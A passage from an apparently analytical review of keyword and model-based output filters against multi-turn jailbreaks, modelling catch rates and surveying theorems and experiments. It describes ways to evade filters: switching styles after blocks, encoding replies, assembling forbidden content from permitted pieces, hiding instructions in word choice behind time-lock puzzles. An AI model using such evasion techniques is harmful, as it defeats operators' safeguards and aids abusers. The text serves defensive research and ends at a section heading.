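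Ending a conversation helps only when an early catch prevents a later miss, and here no conversation contains both. A less extreme split has a similar effect. If the catch rate is 0.9 in half of conversations and 0.1 in the rest, block and end delivers an average of 2.13 harmful replies, compared with the 0.97 that the formula gives for a uniform rate of 0.5. Any spread in the catch rate between conversations raises the block and end average, because conversations with a low rate add more harmful replies than those with a high rate remove. Block and continue delivers 3.0 in all these cases.

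Clustering is likely because a conversation tends to stay on one topic, and a list may cover one topic's vocabulary well and another's badly. Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, measured such a difference for AI agents, which are models that operate other software. A set of 174 regular expressions missed 13.4% of 560 example actions that an agent should not take. It missed 6.1% in one collection and 52.9% in another, which covered subjects the rules did not target, such as cloud credentials. Nobody was adapting the actions to evade the rules. The 6.1% figure makes the rules look better than they are, because developers had added rules after seeing what the earlier version missed in that collection.

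These miss rates are for agents' actions, not chat replies, but they show how misleading an average can be. If two conversation topics had these rates, a long conversation under a block-and-end policy would deliver about 0.07 harmful replies on one topic and 1.12 on the other.

Adding entries can lower a filter's average miss rate without improving the whole system. Yang added a pack of rules for cloud services, which cut the rules' miss rate from 13.4% to 10.0%. In a system that also used three language models as judges, the new rules stopped no additional actions, because other parts of the system already caught the same ones. The original rules were more useful as a second layer. The share of actions that got past both them and one of the judges was 1.3%, close to the 1.4% expected if their errors were independent. For two judges that each missed 10.5% of actions, the share that got past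 both was 5.2%, against an expected 1.1%.

### An attacker who learns from blocks

An adaptive attacker can lower the catch rate without seeing the word list. Suppose the model can express the same harmful content in many styles, and the filter catches every harmful reply in half the styles and none in the other half. The attacker starts with a random style, keeps it as long as harmful replies get through, and switches to another random style whenever the filter blocks one.

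The filter has a 1/2 chance of catching the first harmful reply. It catches the second only if the first style and its replacement both use listed words, which has probability 1/4. For the third, the chance is 1/8. The catch rate falls, even though the list stays the same, because the attacker changes style after each block and keeps any style that gets through.

Over ten turns with *h* = 0.6, the filter now stops only 0.97 harmful replies and lets 5.03 through, compared with 3.0 of each if the attacker chose a new style at random every turn. If the list covers a share *c* of the styles, the filter stops at most *c*/(1 − *c*) harmful replies on average, however long the attack lasts. This limit is one reply if the list covers half of the styles and nine if it covers 90%.

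Block and end does not prevent this learning, because the attacker still remembers earlier conversations when starting a new one. If starting again takes no extra messages, ten messages spread over several conversations also yield 5.03 harmful replies. The total is lower if the attacker has to use some of those messages to rebuild the history that led the model to comply.

In *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities*, Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026) found a similar effect for filters on users' requests. An attacker who learned from blocked requests succeeded 99.4% of the time, compared with 47.2% for an attacker with a fixed strategy.

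Even an attacker who learns nothing from failed attempts benefits from retrying. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) gives an example in which a 1% chance of success per independent attempt yields about a 98% chance of at least one success in 400 attempts. Retries help less when some requests are harder than others, as *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) shows with a model in which each request's chance of success follows a beta distribution. If that distribution has parameters 1 and 9, the average chance is 10%. Fifty attempts at a single random request then succeed at least once 85% of the time, compared with 99.5% when each attempt uses a different random request.

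### What a word list can guarantee

So far *c* has been a number to measure. Several theorems concern whether any filter could raise it to 100% without blocking harmless replies.

Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026), in *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard*, treat a policy as a fixed set of forbidden texts and define an exact filter as one that blocks every text in the set and passes all others. They prove that if a model can produce every finite text, an exact filter exists if and only if the policy is decidable, meaning that some algorithm can always determine whether a text is forbidden.

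If an algorithm can decide whether any given text violates the policy, it can serve as the filter. Conversely, anyone with an exact filter can classify any text by searching for a prompt that makes the model produce that text and checking whether the filter blocks it. If the policy is undecidable, every filter makes infinitely many errors, because a programmer could correct a finite number with a list of exceptions and so make the filter exact.

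A program can check a reply against a finite list of banned phrases in a single pass, so a keyword filter can enforce its list perfectly. It still makes errors because the list only approximates the kind of content the operator wants to stop.

The gap between what a filter matches and what counts as harmful can close when the forbidden content is a finite list of secrets and the test for harm is also literal. *Checking Leakage Witnesses versus Certifying Bounded Non-Leakage* (2026) proves that a filter never delivers a leak if it can run the judge's test and has a safe reply to send instead.

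### Undecidable meaning and reversible disguises

In *LLM Censorship*, Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023) distinguish syntactic rules, such as a list of banned words, from semantic rules about what a text means or does. They use Rice's theorem to argue that no filter can always enforce semantic rules on computer programs. Under the theorem, no algorithm can decide for every program whether it has a given behaviour, unless all programs have it or none do.

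The theorem holds because harm can depend on whether a calculation ever finishes. For any program A, there is a second program that simulates A and does something harmful if and only if the simulation finishes. A filter that always judged such programs correctly would reveal whether A finishes, and Turing proved that no algorithm can determine this for every program.

Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem does not strictly apply to real systems, because these have finite memory and replies of limited length. Amer and colleagues point out that a length limit makes the set of forbidden texts finite, so an exact filter must exist. That filter could in principle be an enormous table, but for an undecidable policy no single algorithm can produce the right table for every length limit. The argument also concerns programs and instructions that a machine follows exactly, so it is more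 relevant to malware than to insults or persuasion.

Glukhov and colleagues have a second proof that works for replies of limited length. It rests on four assumptions:

- The model can apply any reversible transformation to its reply if the user describes it.
- The user may know how to reverse the transformation.
- A forbidden text remains forbidden when its recipient can recover it from its disguise.
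- The filter does not know which transformations the user can reverse.

Suppose that some texts are permitted and others are forbidden. We can then pair a group of forbidden texts with an equally large group of permitted ones. This pairing is a reversible transformation, so any permitted text in the group could be an encoding of a forbidden one. The filter cannot rule this out from the reply alone, so under the third assumption it would have to block the permitted text too. The only consistent policies are therefore to permit everything or to permit nothing.

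This result applies to every filter that judges meaning from the output alone, including one that uses a powerful language model, but it rests on strong assumptions. Glukhov and colleagues note that models often make mistakes when carrying out complicated transformations, though a tool that runs code can help. They also note that the strict result does not cover a filter that can see the user's request as well as the reply.

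Keyword lists fail under much weaker assumptions than filters that judge meaning. Such a filter fails only if it cannot recover the content from its disguise, but a word list misses any reply that avoids its entries, even if every reader would understand it at once. Paraphrase, which lowers catch rates in experiments, requires only ordinary writing ability from the model and no decoding by the user. Glukhov and colleagues say that a much stricter syntactic filter, which allows only replies approved in advance, could avoid the problem but would make the model far less useful.

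### Harmful wholes from permitted parts

Glukhov and colleagues also consider users who obtain permitted pieces and assemble them into something forbidden. They write the forbidden text as *w* = *S*(*e*<sub>1</sub>, …, *e<sub>n</sub>*), where the *e*'s are the pieces and *S* is the structure that joins them. Any text can be broken down into smaller pieces, and eventually into single letters, which a useful model must be free to write. A filter that checks each piece separately therefore cannot prevent users from assembling *w* without blocking ordinary replies. In principle, two different permitted replies are enough, since the choice between them conveys one bit of information.

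The argument applies to both literal and semantic filters, but it does not mean that every such attack is practical. The user must know which pieces to request and how to combine them, and a user who can already spell out the forbidden text learns nothing by getting it letter by letter.

Glukhov and colleagues assume that the user requests the pieces in separate conversations, so the filter never processes them together. In a multi-turn jailbreak, the pieces may all be in one conversation, and a filter that evaluates meaning could check the whole transcript. Checking the whole transcript doesn't help a filter that uses a list of single words, because a word that is absent from every reply is also absent from the transcript. A rule that looks for several words together could find a match, but only if someone had anticipated the combination.

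Needing several pieces can also make an attack harder. Suppose a forbidden output has four essential pieces and the filter independently misses each one half the time. The attacker gets all four 6% of the time with one try per piece, and 59% of the time with three. A count of delivered harmful turns does not capture this, because three of the four pieces would count as three harmful turns even if they were useless without the fourth.

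### Limits on computing power

Even when an exact filter exists, it may take too long to run. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) studies this problem using time-lock puzzles, which are quick to create but take a set amount of computing time to solve. The best-known kind requires the solver to square a number repeatedly, each time keeping only the remainder after division by the product of two large primes. Someone who knows the primes can take a shortcut, but everyone else is assumed to need all the steps, even with many computers working at once.

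Ball and colleagues construct a model and a set of harmful prompts that no input filter much faster than the model can distinguish from innocent ones. Each harmful prompt hides an instruction in the seemingly random word choices of an innocent text. Reading the instruction requires solving a puzzle, which the model has time to do but the filter does not.

Their theorem on output filters holds even if the filter runs for longer than the model. For every language model, they construct a second model with a similar running time and a definition of harm under which the second model's outputs are harmful. If time-lock puzzles exist, no efficient filter can distinguish those outputs from the first model's. The proof again hides the harmful content in the choice of words, this time behind a puzzle too slow for any efficient filter to solve. The second model creates the puzzle, so it can use the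 primes to take the shortcut, but the filter would have to go through every step. The definition of harm can depend on the puzzle's solution, even though no efficient filter can compute it, because the definition represents what happens in the world.

A keyword filter is a very fast program, so both theorems apply to it, as they do to classifiers and language-model judges. *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (2025) concludes more broadly that no human or AI system can reliably find information hidden this way by inspecting outputs alone. It proposes comparing the probabilities that several models assign to an output.

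These theorems show only that some models defeat all efficient filters, and those models may not include commercial chatbots. Ball and colleagues acknowledge that the models they construct may behave in contrived ways, but note that weaknesses in cryptography that seemed artificial have later led to real attacks. They also state that an output filter is trivial to build when harm is easy to recognise. A word list for slurs is much closer to that easy case than a filter for business plans that covertly discriminate against some customers.

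In *On the Limits of Support-Preserving Alignment and Bounded Filtering*, Dutt, Mao and Chattopadhyay (2026) combine a limited filter with safety training that makes harmful replies less likely but never impossible. They compare such filters with an ideal filter, which would remove all harmful replies and nothing else. They argue that if one-way functions (functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse) exist, then for some models the output of every efficient filter without access to the model's internals differs from the ideal filter's output by at least a fixed amount.

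That difference counts harmless replies that the filter withholds as well as harmful ones that it delivers, so it does not measure the rate of delivered harm. A filter that withheld everything would deliver no harm and still be far from the ideal. Dutt and colleagues go further and propose that for any fixed number of queries to the model, the rate of delivered harm stays above some positive minimum. This cannot be true of a filter that can refuse every time.

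They also give a lower bound on the remaining harm for filters that learn about the model only through *m* statistical measurements. The bound is on the order of *d*/*m*, where *d* measures the complexity of the harmful content. It approaches zero as *m* grows, and it too disappears if the filter can always refuse.

Dutt and colleagues tested the idea by sampling up to 64 replies to a prompt and returning the one that a keyword filter scored as least risky. The harmful rate for a small Llama model was 42% with one reply, 28% with 16 and 26% with 64. For a much larger Nemotron model, it was 24%, 12% and 9%. They describe this as a plateau above zero, but both rates still fell between 16 and 64 replies. They also used keywords to decide which replies were harmful, so their evaluation could miss the same harmful replies as the filter.

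In *The Defense Trilemma*, Bhatt, Munshi and colleagues (2026) prove that a program that rewrites prompts cannot make every output safe if it leaves safe prompts unchanged and always rewrites similar prompts in similar ways. The theorem does not apply to keyword output filters, because they explicitly exclude output filters and hard blocklists, which can treat two almost identical texts differently. In a related result for finite sets, a rewriter that leaves safe prompts unchanged and makes all the others safe must turn some different prompts into the same one. Bhatt and colleagues regard this loss of information as the way such a defence works. A keyword filter does something similar to outputs when it replaces many different replies with one refusal notice.

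### Worst cases and ordinary attackers

Amer and colleagues prove that, for any fixed probability distribution of replies, a filter can have infinitely many possible errors and still make very few in practice. For any small δ > 0, some finite collection of texts accounts for more than 1 − δ of the replies. A filter that passes only the harmless texts in that collection never delivers a harmful reply, and it blocks a harmless one with probability less than δ. The proof shows only that such a filter exists. Building it would still require someone to classify every text in the collection correctly.

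A fixed distribution is a reasonable assumption for users who don't adapt to the filter. For those who do, Amer and colleagues give a separate bound. If a share α of uses are attacks, an attack gets a harmful reply past the filter with probability σ, and each such reply does at least λ of damage, the expected damage per use is at least ασλ. If one use in a thousand is an attack and half of attacks succeed, at least 500 harmful replies get through in a million uses, however accurate the filter is on everyone else. Amer and colleagues therefore recommend that a rule against a type of content specify a tolerated error rate, the expected use and the type of attacker.

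How much a keyword filter helps therefore depends on who is attacking. Suppose 90% of attackers never adapt and receive 3.0 harmful replies each under block and continue, while the other 10% learn from blocks and receive 5.03. The average is 3.2, so the filter still removes almost half of the 6 that each attacker would receive without it. Attackers' skill does vary widely. About three-quarters of the participants in Gray Swan's November contest never achieved a break. Halving the total is a real benefit for abusive messages, where the damage grows with volume, but it helps much less with instructions that one successful attacker can publish for everyone else.

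## Experiments with output filters in multi-turn conversations

No published experiment counts the harmful turns in the same multi-turn attacks with and without a keyword output filter, but four studies each use part of that design.

Debenedetti, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Dataset and Lessons Learned from the 2024 SaTML LLM Capture-the-Flag Competition*, describe multi-turn attacks on chatbots that could have literal output filters, although these protected a secret string rather than blocking harmful content. Tan, Igarashi and Echizen (2026), in *HRGuard*, applied an output filter to eight models, but a language model decided what to block. *D-Judge* tested live attacks against one model behind a series of defences. Gibbs, Kosak-Hine and colleagues (2024), in *Emerging Vulnerabilities in Frontier Models*, sent the same content in one message or several and filtered the user's side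 of the conversation.

| Study | Text checked | Basis of the decision | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debenedetti and colleagues | Replies | Literal matching, a language model or both | Live, any number of turns |
| Tan and colleagues | Replies | Language model | Replay, five turns |
| *D-Judge* | Replies | None (rewrites every reply) | Live, several turns |
| Gibbs and colleagues | Requests | Language model | Messages written in advance, one or several turns |

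Two other tests are less relevant than they sound. Niloy and Rahaman's keyword blacklist checked single requests against nine regular expressions and did not check replies. The defence that *SoK* calls an output filter does check replies, but it withholds any reply that contains no refusal phrase, so it would block harmless text with no forbidden words, such as a cake recipe.

### Literal filters guarding a secret

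In the 2024 competition, each chatbot had a short secret in its instructions. Defending teams could add more instructions, a program that edited the chatbot's replies, and a second language model that edited them again. The chatbots ran on GPT-3.5 or Llama 2 70B. The organisers accepted 44 defences after checking that each still answered unrelated questions. Rival teams then attacked these defences in 137,063 conversations. They extracted the secret in 5,461 of the conversations, or 4%, and broke every defence at least once.

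All three winning defences included a program that matched the secret and simple variants of it, such as different capitalisation. They also planted decoy secrets, and nobody attacked the same chatbots with the filters turned off, so the filters' own contribution is unknown.

Most conversations contained a single message from the attacker. Figures from Debenedetti and colleagues imply that about 3% of these succeeded, compared with 5% of conversations with two messages, 9% with three and 11% with four to seven. The rate was between 5% and 6% in longer conversations. Length may not have caused these differences, since attackers could choose to continue a conversation when an attack seemed to be working.

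Literal matching is much better suited to catching secrets, which have a fixed spelling, than harmful advice. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026), which also concerns secrets, found that adding an output filter to a defence, with nothing else changed, cut leaks from 23 in 5,000 attacks to none.

The competition's public records contain each reply before and after every filter, so a researcher could count how many leaks the model generated at each turn and how many reached the attacker. The success labels would need careful handling because some attackers collected a secret piece by piece over several conversations, and the records mark only the last of these as a success.

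### Ending the conversation at the first harmful reply

Tan and colleagues studied requests for help manipulating another person in a close relationship. Their test has 1,000 conversations, each with five user messages written in advance. The user is a would-be manipulator in half of the conversations and a possible victim seeking advice in the other half. The first message describes the situation, and the later ones ask for increasingly practical help.

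Their output filter, Postgate, passes each recorded reply to GPT-4o-mini, which labels features such as isolating someone from friends. Each feature has a weight (3 for isolation, 5 for grooming someone for money, −4 for a proper refusal), and the weighted labels add up to a risk score *r<sub>t</sub>* for turn *t*. The filter also keeps a running total,

*c<sub>t</sub>* = max(0, 0.85 *c*<sub>*t*−1</sub> + *r<sub>t</sub>*),

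so that several mildly suspicious replies can add up. It triggers if *r<sub>t</sub>* reaches 5, if *c<sub>t</sub>* reaches 6, or if one of several serious patterns appears. It then replaces the reply with a fixed refusal and drops the rest of the conversation. This is block and end, applied in a replay test. A companion filter, Pregate, scores the user's messages in the same way before the model replies, and it ran live.

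The table gives the share of the manipulators' 500 conversations with each model that GPT-4o-mini rated harmful.

| Model | No filter | Filter on requests | Filter on replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 74.8% | 4.4% | 0.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 74.0% | 72.6% | 0.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 72.8% | 5.8% | 0.0% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 79.4% | 8.0% | 79.6% |
| Gemma-4-26B | 91.6% | 0.0% | 0.2% |
| Kimi-VL-A3B | 71.8% | 7.4% | 0.0% |
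| DeepSeek-v4-pro | 78.8% | 2.6% | 0.4% |
| DeepSeek-v4-flash | 88.2% | 3.4% | 0.6% |

For seven of the eight models, the output filter removed nearly everything the judge considered harmful. A result of zero in 500 conversations is compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.6%.

Both failures are probably faults in the test rather than real differences between the models. The request filter checks only the user's messages, which are the same for every model, so it should trigger on the same conversations each time. Llama-3.1-8B's behaviour therefore can't explain why the filter had almost no effect when tested with that model.

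The failure on Qwen2.5-14B is also suspicious. The filter on replies triggered on an average of 48.49% of conversations across the models. Because it skipped the victims' half, it could trigger on at most about 50% for any one model. If the average covers all eight models, the filter must have triggered on at least 38% of Qwen2.5-14B's conversations. Yet the share of that model's conversations with a refusal barely changed, from 25.7% to 26.2%. The judge may have received the unfiltered recordings by mistake. Tan and colleagues suggest only that the result may be sensitive to the source transcripts or to the scoring of turns.

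The study gives each conversation a single harm score, so it has no count of harmful turns. The closest measure is when the filter first triggered. In conversations where it did, this happened at turn 1.84 on average, so the user received an average of 0.84 of the model's own replies, out of a possible five. For most models, the filter triggered most often on the second turn, which is the first to contain a request, so little of the multi-turn attack was left to test.

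The running total made almost no difference either. A rule that used only the current reply's score triggered just as often, because replies to manipulators typically scored 13 to 15, far above the threshold of 5. The conversations were evidently too blatant to test whether including scores from earlier turns helps.

### One model as filter and judge

GPT-4o-mini both ran the filter and scored the results. Once the filter has removed what the model classifies as harmful, the same model will score little of the remaining text as harmful. Tan and colleagues therefore repeated the scoring with three other models, excluding each model's own conversations from the set it scored.

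With DeepSeek-v4-flash as the judge, the share of conversations rated harmful fell from 34.76% without a filter to 1.30% with the filter on replies. Both figures include the victims' conversations, so the rates for manipulators alone would be about twice as high.

It is unclear how independent this check was. In the main text, DeepSeek only scores finished conversations, but in an appendix it also runs the filter. The average also appears to contain a copying error, since Gemma's scores without a filter and with the filter on replies are identical to GPT-4o-mini's. With Gemma excluded, the filter lowers the average from 31.6% to 0.1%, so the apparent error makes the filter look slightly worse than it was.

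The other two judges disagreed about how much harm there was before filtering. With Qwen2.5-7B as judge, the share of conversations rated harmful fell from 8.94% to 0.94%. With Llama-3.2-3B, it rose from 50.24% to 70.39%, while the share with a refusal rose from 58.70% to 81.39%. Llama-3.2-3B evidently rated many refusals as harmful. The filter's fixed refusal mentions manipulation, deception and coercion, and a small model may have reacted to those words, though nobody has tested this.

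Two people also labelled 160 of the conversations. They agreed on harmfulness in 88.8% of cases, but much of that agreement could have arisen by chance (Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance, was 0.52). Cases that both the people and GPT-4o-mini labelled harmful were uncommon. The evidence that harmful replies fell is therefore stronger than the evidence for how much they fell.

### Replacing replies and letting the conversation continue

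Tan and colleagues also ran three ready-made safety classifiers over the recordings from four of the models. Each classifier replaced the replies it flagged as unsafe but kept the rest of the conversation, as block and continue does. The table gives the share of all 1,000 conversations that GPT-4o-mini then rated harmful.

| Model | No filter | Llama Guard | ShieldGemma | Qwen3Guard | Postgate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
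| DeepSeek-v4-flash | 46.9% | 29.6% | 45.2% | 43.4% | 3.3% |
| DeepSeek-v4-pro | 44.0% | 29.5% | 42.3% | 39.9% | 4.8% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 37.4% | 23.2% | 36.8% | 36.0% | 0.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 36.4% | 24.7% | 36.5% | 36.0% | 0.0% |

Llama Guard removed about a third of the harmful conversations from each model, and the other two removed less than a tenth. Ending the conversation may account for some of Postgate's advantage, but Postgate also had labels written for this kind of manipulation, and its own judge scored the results. A fair comparison would either end the conversation at Llama Guard's first match or let it continue after Postgate's, but the study did neither.

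A word list would probably struggle with this material too. The harmful replies often sounded polite and caring, and the harm lay in the timing and planning of messages. Victims and manipulators also discuss the same subjects. In the main test, the testers told the filter which conversations were the victims', so it skipped them. When it had to check every conversation, it wrongly blocked 7.6% of victims' conversations with Llama-3.2-3B and 5.2% with DeepSeek-v4-pro.

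Filtering replies worked better than filtering requests when the requests were worded less directly. Half of the conversations used less direct wording for the same requests. Across the four models with separate results, the request filter left no harmful conversations among the manipulators' direct versions but between 5.2% and 11.6% among the reworded ones. The reply filter left at most 0.8% in either half, because the models' answers to reworded requests were still recognisably harmful. A keyword output filter would have this advantage only where the answers still contained listed words.

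A filter can close the conversation after several matches, as a compromise between blocking one reply and closing the conversation at the first match. In *Gandalf the Red*, Pfister, Volhejn and colleagues (2025) study defences that limit how often one session can trigger the filter. They collected 279,000 attacks from players who tried to make a chatbot reveal a password, and they conclude that defences that take earlier exchanges into account are effective.

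In the simple probability model with a constant catch rate *c*, if the conversation is closed at the *k*th match, at most *k*(1 − *c*)/*c* harmful replies get through on average. With a catch rate of 50%, waiting for the third match instead of closing at the first raises this limit from one harmful reply to three. Waiting also makes ordinary customers less likely to lose a conversation by mistake. If the filter wrongly matches 1% of harmless replies, the chance of losing a 20-reply conversation falls from 18% to 0.1%.

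### Attackers who depend on feedback

The replay in *HRGuard* could not show how an attacker would respond to a block. *D-Judge* ran five automated attack methods live against GPT-4o, each with the same 159 harmful requests. Without a defence, the attacks succeeded 58.3% of the time on average. Three safety classifiers that judge messages one at a time, including Llama Guard, reduced the average to between 40.4% and 48.1%, so the best of them prevented less than a third of the successes. This is the closest available live test of a conventional filter over many turns.

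*D-Judge* proposes a defence in which a second language model rewrites every reply, without withholding any, so that it keeps its meaning but looks more harmful to the model that scores the attacker's progress. The attacker may then stop before the attack has succeeded, or build its next message on a reply that made no real progress. The system compares the meaning of the original and rewritten replies and, if they differ, tries again, up to five times.

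With the defence, the average attack success rate fell to 8.6%. The attack method that succeeded most often against the defence still worked 17.0% of the time, compared with 73.0% without it. With 159 requests, the 95% confidence interval around 17.0% runs from about 12% to 24%.

These rates measure how often the model generated harmful answers. The testers scored the model's original reply at the point where the attack ended, because the rewriting could have misled a judge that read the rewritten version. The user would still receive the meaning of a harmful answer in other words, so the defence works only by making such answers rarer, which is the opposite of how a keyword output filter works in a replay.

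Attackers that gave up too soon account for only part of the effect. When the best-performing attack method carried on after receiving a maximum score, it succeeded 30.8% of the time, compared with 17.0% when it stopped there and 73.0% without the defence. The choice of scoring model mattered as well:

| Attacker's scoring model | No defence | With rewriting |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 51.6% | 6.4% |
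| Gemini 3 Flash | 59.8% | 25.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 65.2% | 34.8% |

The rewriting removed seven-eighths of the successful attacks when GPT-4o did the scoring, but less than half when GPT-5.4 did. A version that made replies look less harmful cut the success rate from 73.0% to 34.8% and raised the average number of rewritten requests per attack from 7.56 to 10.44. Misleading scores of either kind evidently disrupt an automated attacker.

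*D-Judge* states that the defence will probably fail against an attacker who prepares the messages on another model and needs no feedback from the defended one. A person who reads the replies and can recognise a useful answer would probably also be hard to mislead, though the tests did not include such a person.

When a keyword filter blocks a reply, it also gives the attacker accurate feedback. Replacing the reply with an ordinary-looking change of subject would reveal less than an explicit notice, but no study has compared the two for a keyword filter.

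### The same content in one message or several

Gibbs and colleagues tested whether splitting a request across turns matters when its content stays the same. They disguised harmful requests in code, then sent each one both as a single message and in several parts. They labelled the results by hand for 382 requests across eight models, from GPT-3.5 to Claude 3 Opus. The success rates were similar, at 21.0% for single messages and 24.1% for requests sent in parts.

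The averages were similar, but some attacks worked in only one format. Of the attacks that worked on Claude 3 Opus in at least one format, 41.7% worked only over several turns and 8.3% only as a single message. With GPT-3.5, none worked only over several turns and 33.3% worked only as a single message. Gibbs and colleagues suggest that weaker models often failed to follow the longer version. However, the samples are small. The percentages for Claude 3 Opus would fit five and one out of twelve attacks, and each request ran only once.

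They also tested two filters on the user's messages, NeMo Guardrails (a toolkit for adding checks to chatbots) and their own language-model judge. Each ran on either GPT-3.5 or GPT-4. A conversation counted as blocked if the filter flagged any message in it. The middle three columns show the share of attacks that got past the filter.

| Filter | Single message | Several messages, each checked alone | Several messages, with history | Harmless conversations flagged |
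|---|---|---|---|---|
| NeMo, GPT-3.5 | 50.0% | 45.5% | 62.2% | 0% |
| NeMo, GPT-4 | 51.8% | 0% | 0% | 96.1% |
| Judge, GPT-3.5 | 27.2% | 5.2% | 17.5% | 6.4% |
| Judge, GPT-4 | 14.1% | 0% | 0% | 2.1% |

When the filters checked each message alone, they all stopped more of the attacks divided across several messages than of those sent in one. One reason is that a filter checking ten messages has ten chances to flag the conversation. With a low threshold, it blocks nearly every conversation, as NeMo with GPT-4 did even with harmless ones. Giving the filters access to the history let more attacks through with GPT-3.5, although it should have helped them put the parts together.

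Gibbs and colleagues suspect that the filters often relied on shortcuts such as the presence of harmful-seeming words. In support of this, the GPT-4 judge flagged 35.71% of harmless requests that contained such words, for instance about preventing domestic abuse, but 2.1% of those that didn't. Although these filters use language models, they seem to share this weakness with keyword filters.

Some of the attacks also asked the model to reply in code, and a literal output filter would have found no listed English words in a correctly coded reply. Among the multi-turn attacks that the model understood, 54.1% of those asking for a coded reply succeeded, compared with 26.7% of the rest. Over all multi-turn attacks, including those the model did not understand, the two rates were nearly equal (23.7% and 24.5%), but newer models are much better at following such instructions.

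### Why one list could suit one model and not another

The two odd results in *HRGuard* are probably faults, so no experiment yet shows an output filter that works on one model's conversations and fails on another's. There are still good reasons to expect this of a keyword filter. The best supported is that models differ in how much harmful content they write. *MultiBreak* sent the same prepared attacks of two to six turns to five models and describes how each model tends to refuse.

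| Model | Typical refusal | Success, Llama Guard as judge | Success, GPT-4o-mini as judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | Mixes disclaimers with harmful content, sometimes changes language | 83.3% | 26.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | Rare, and continues after a warning | 81.1% | 48.0% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | Rare, and continues after a warning | 74.8% | 80.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Short and direct | 68.2% | 63.0% |
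| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | Structured explanation | 67.7% | 69.6% |

Even these baselines depend on which model judges the replies. The DeepSeek model was the most vulnerable under Llama Guard and the least vulnerable under GPT-4o-mini. Llama Guard matched human labels on 77.2% of that model's replies, while a GPT judge matched them on only 13.4%. For GPT-4.1-mini's replies, the GPT judge matched human labels 91.3% of the time, compared with 79.2% for Llama Guard.

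The baseline can also affect the catch rate. Suppose that 60 of 100 harmful requests would lead to answers with listed words and 40 to answers without them. If a model answers them all, the list catches 60% of its harmful replies. A safer model might refuse 50 of the 60 and 10 of the 40, because it recognises the blunt requests most easily. It would write 40 harmful replies, of which the list would catch 10, or 25%. The list would look much weaker on the safer model, even though both models use the same words when they answer the same request.

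No test of output filters has looked for this overlap, but a test of request filters suggests it exists. On the attacks in *Which Defense Closes Which Threat?* (2026), a regular-expression filter overlapped so much with Gemini's own refusals that using both added no measurable protection. Gemini had seemed to catch more in a sample of 25 attack templates, but the difference disappeared in the full set.

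Vocabulary is another untested explanation. In *MultiBreak*'s sample conversations, the DeepSeek model begins a harmful answer in English and switches to Chinese mid-sentence. An English word list would not match the Chinese words. The subject of the conversation probably matters too. *MultiBreak* tested two other defences that were good at preventing help with computer intrusion but let many attacks succeed in areas such as medical and financial advice. A word list might show a similar pattern, since harmful medical advice can consist entirely of words that pharmacists use every day.

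Keyword filters can also block refusals. In the same samples, Gemini's refusal names the subject of the request, while Llama's four-word refusal does not. A keyword list that included the subject would block Gemini's refusal, a false positive, and let Llama's through. Under block and end, the false positive would close the conversation and prevent any harmful reply that might have come later. The filter would then appear to work better on Gemini, but only because Gemini's refusal names the subject.

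A model's behavior after refusing could matter just as much. According to *MultiBreak*, Gemini's explanations keep the conversation safe over later turns, while GPT-4.1-mini and Qwen3 keep engaging after a warning, which may make them easier to lead back to the subject. If that is right, withholding a reply would delay an attacker longer with Gemini than with GPT-4.1-mini.

The evidence for this is weak. *MultiBreak* gives one example of each style and does not test different styles in the same model. It says Llama's short refusals stop the dialogue early, but its user messages were written in advance, so the next one was sent regardless of the model's reply. Attacks on Gemini also succeeded more than two-thirds of the time, despite its supposedly safe style.

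Older evidence suggests that harmful replies tend to follow one another. *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (2022) generated 4,000 conversations with a chatbot for each of several attack methods. The more of the chatbot's previous replies had been offensive, the more likely the next one was to be offensive, and the paper recommends stopping such conversations as soon as possible. Part of this pattern may be due to some conversations being about provocative subjects from the start. In that case, removing one offensive reply from the history would not make the next one milder.

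If an earlier harmful reply does cause a later one, the benefit of removing it would depend on how strongly each model imitates its own earlier answers. A tester could measure the benefit by pausing conversations with several models after the same harmful reply, replacing that reply with a refusal notice in half of the conversations, and sending the same next message in all of them. No published study has run this experiment with a keyword filter.

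## Experiments with exact strings, paraphrase and obfuscation

Literal matching is most likely to work on a short list of secrets, such as the passwords in a chatbot's instructions, partly because a password rarely appears by accident in a harmless reply.

### Three secrets and 15,000 attacks

In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models*, Deep and colleagues put three secrets in a chatbot's instructions: an authentication token, a database ID and an escalation code. A second model played the attacker. In each round it sent ten messages, and the five that scored best became the starting point for new ones. Both models were Gemini 2.5 Pro with its safety filters turned off.

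The score counted only literal matches. Each secret in a reply added 0.30, the chatbot's name added 0.10, and each run of seven or more consecutive words from the instructions added 0.05. Deep and colleagues treated a score of 0.9 as a critical leak and tested each defence for up to 500 rounds.

| Defence | Round of the first critical leak |
|---|---|
| Filter on requests | 39 |
| Security rules in the instructions | 49 |
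| Markers around the user's text | 84 |
| Instructions that claim priority over the user | 247 |
| Security rules at the start and end of the instructions | 277 |
| Filter on replies | None in 500 rounds |

The filter on requests failed first, although it combined regular expressions with a language model that looked for attacks. Deep and colleagues argue that it had to anticipate endless ways of asking for a secret, whereas the filter on replies only needed to recognise the secret itself. The order of the other defences may be partly due to chance, since each figure appears to come from a single campaign.

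Short tests would have understated the leakage. With the security rules at both ends, 0.4% of cases leaked something over 25 rounds, and the worst score was 0.05. By round 277, the leak rate had risen to 3.8% and the worst score to 0.95.

Deep and colleagues then ran the output filter alone three times, for 500 rounds each. None of the 15,000 attacks produced a leak, and neither did three more runs in which they combined the filter with all the other defences. (They give 15,000 as the total for all six runs, but six runs of 5,000 attacks make 30,000.)

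### When the filter and the score use the same test

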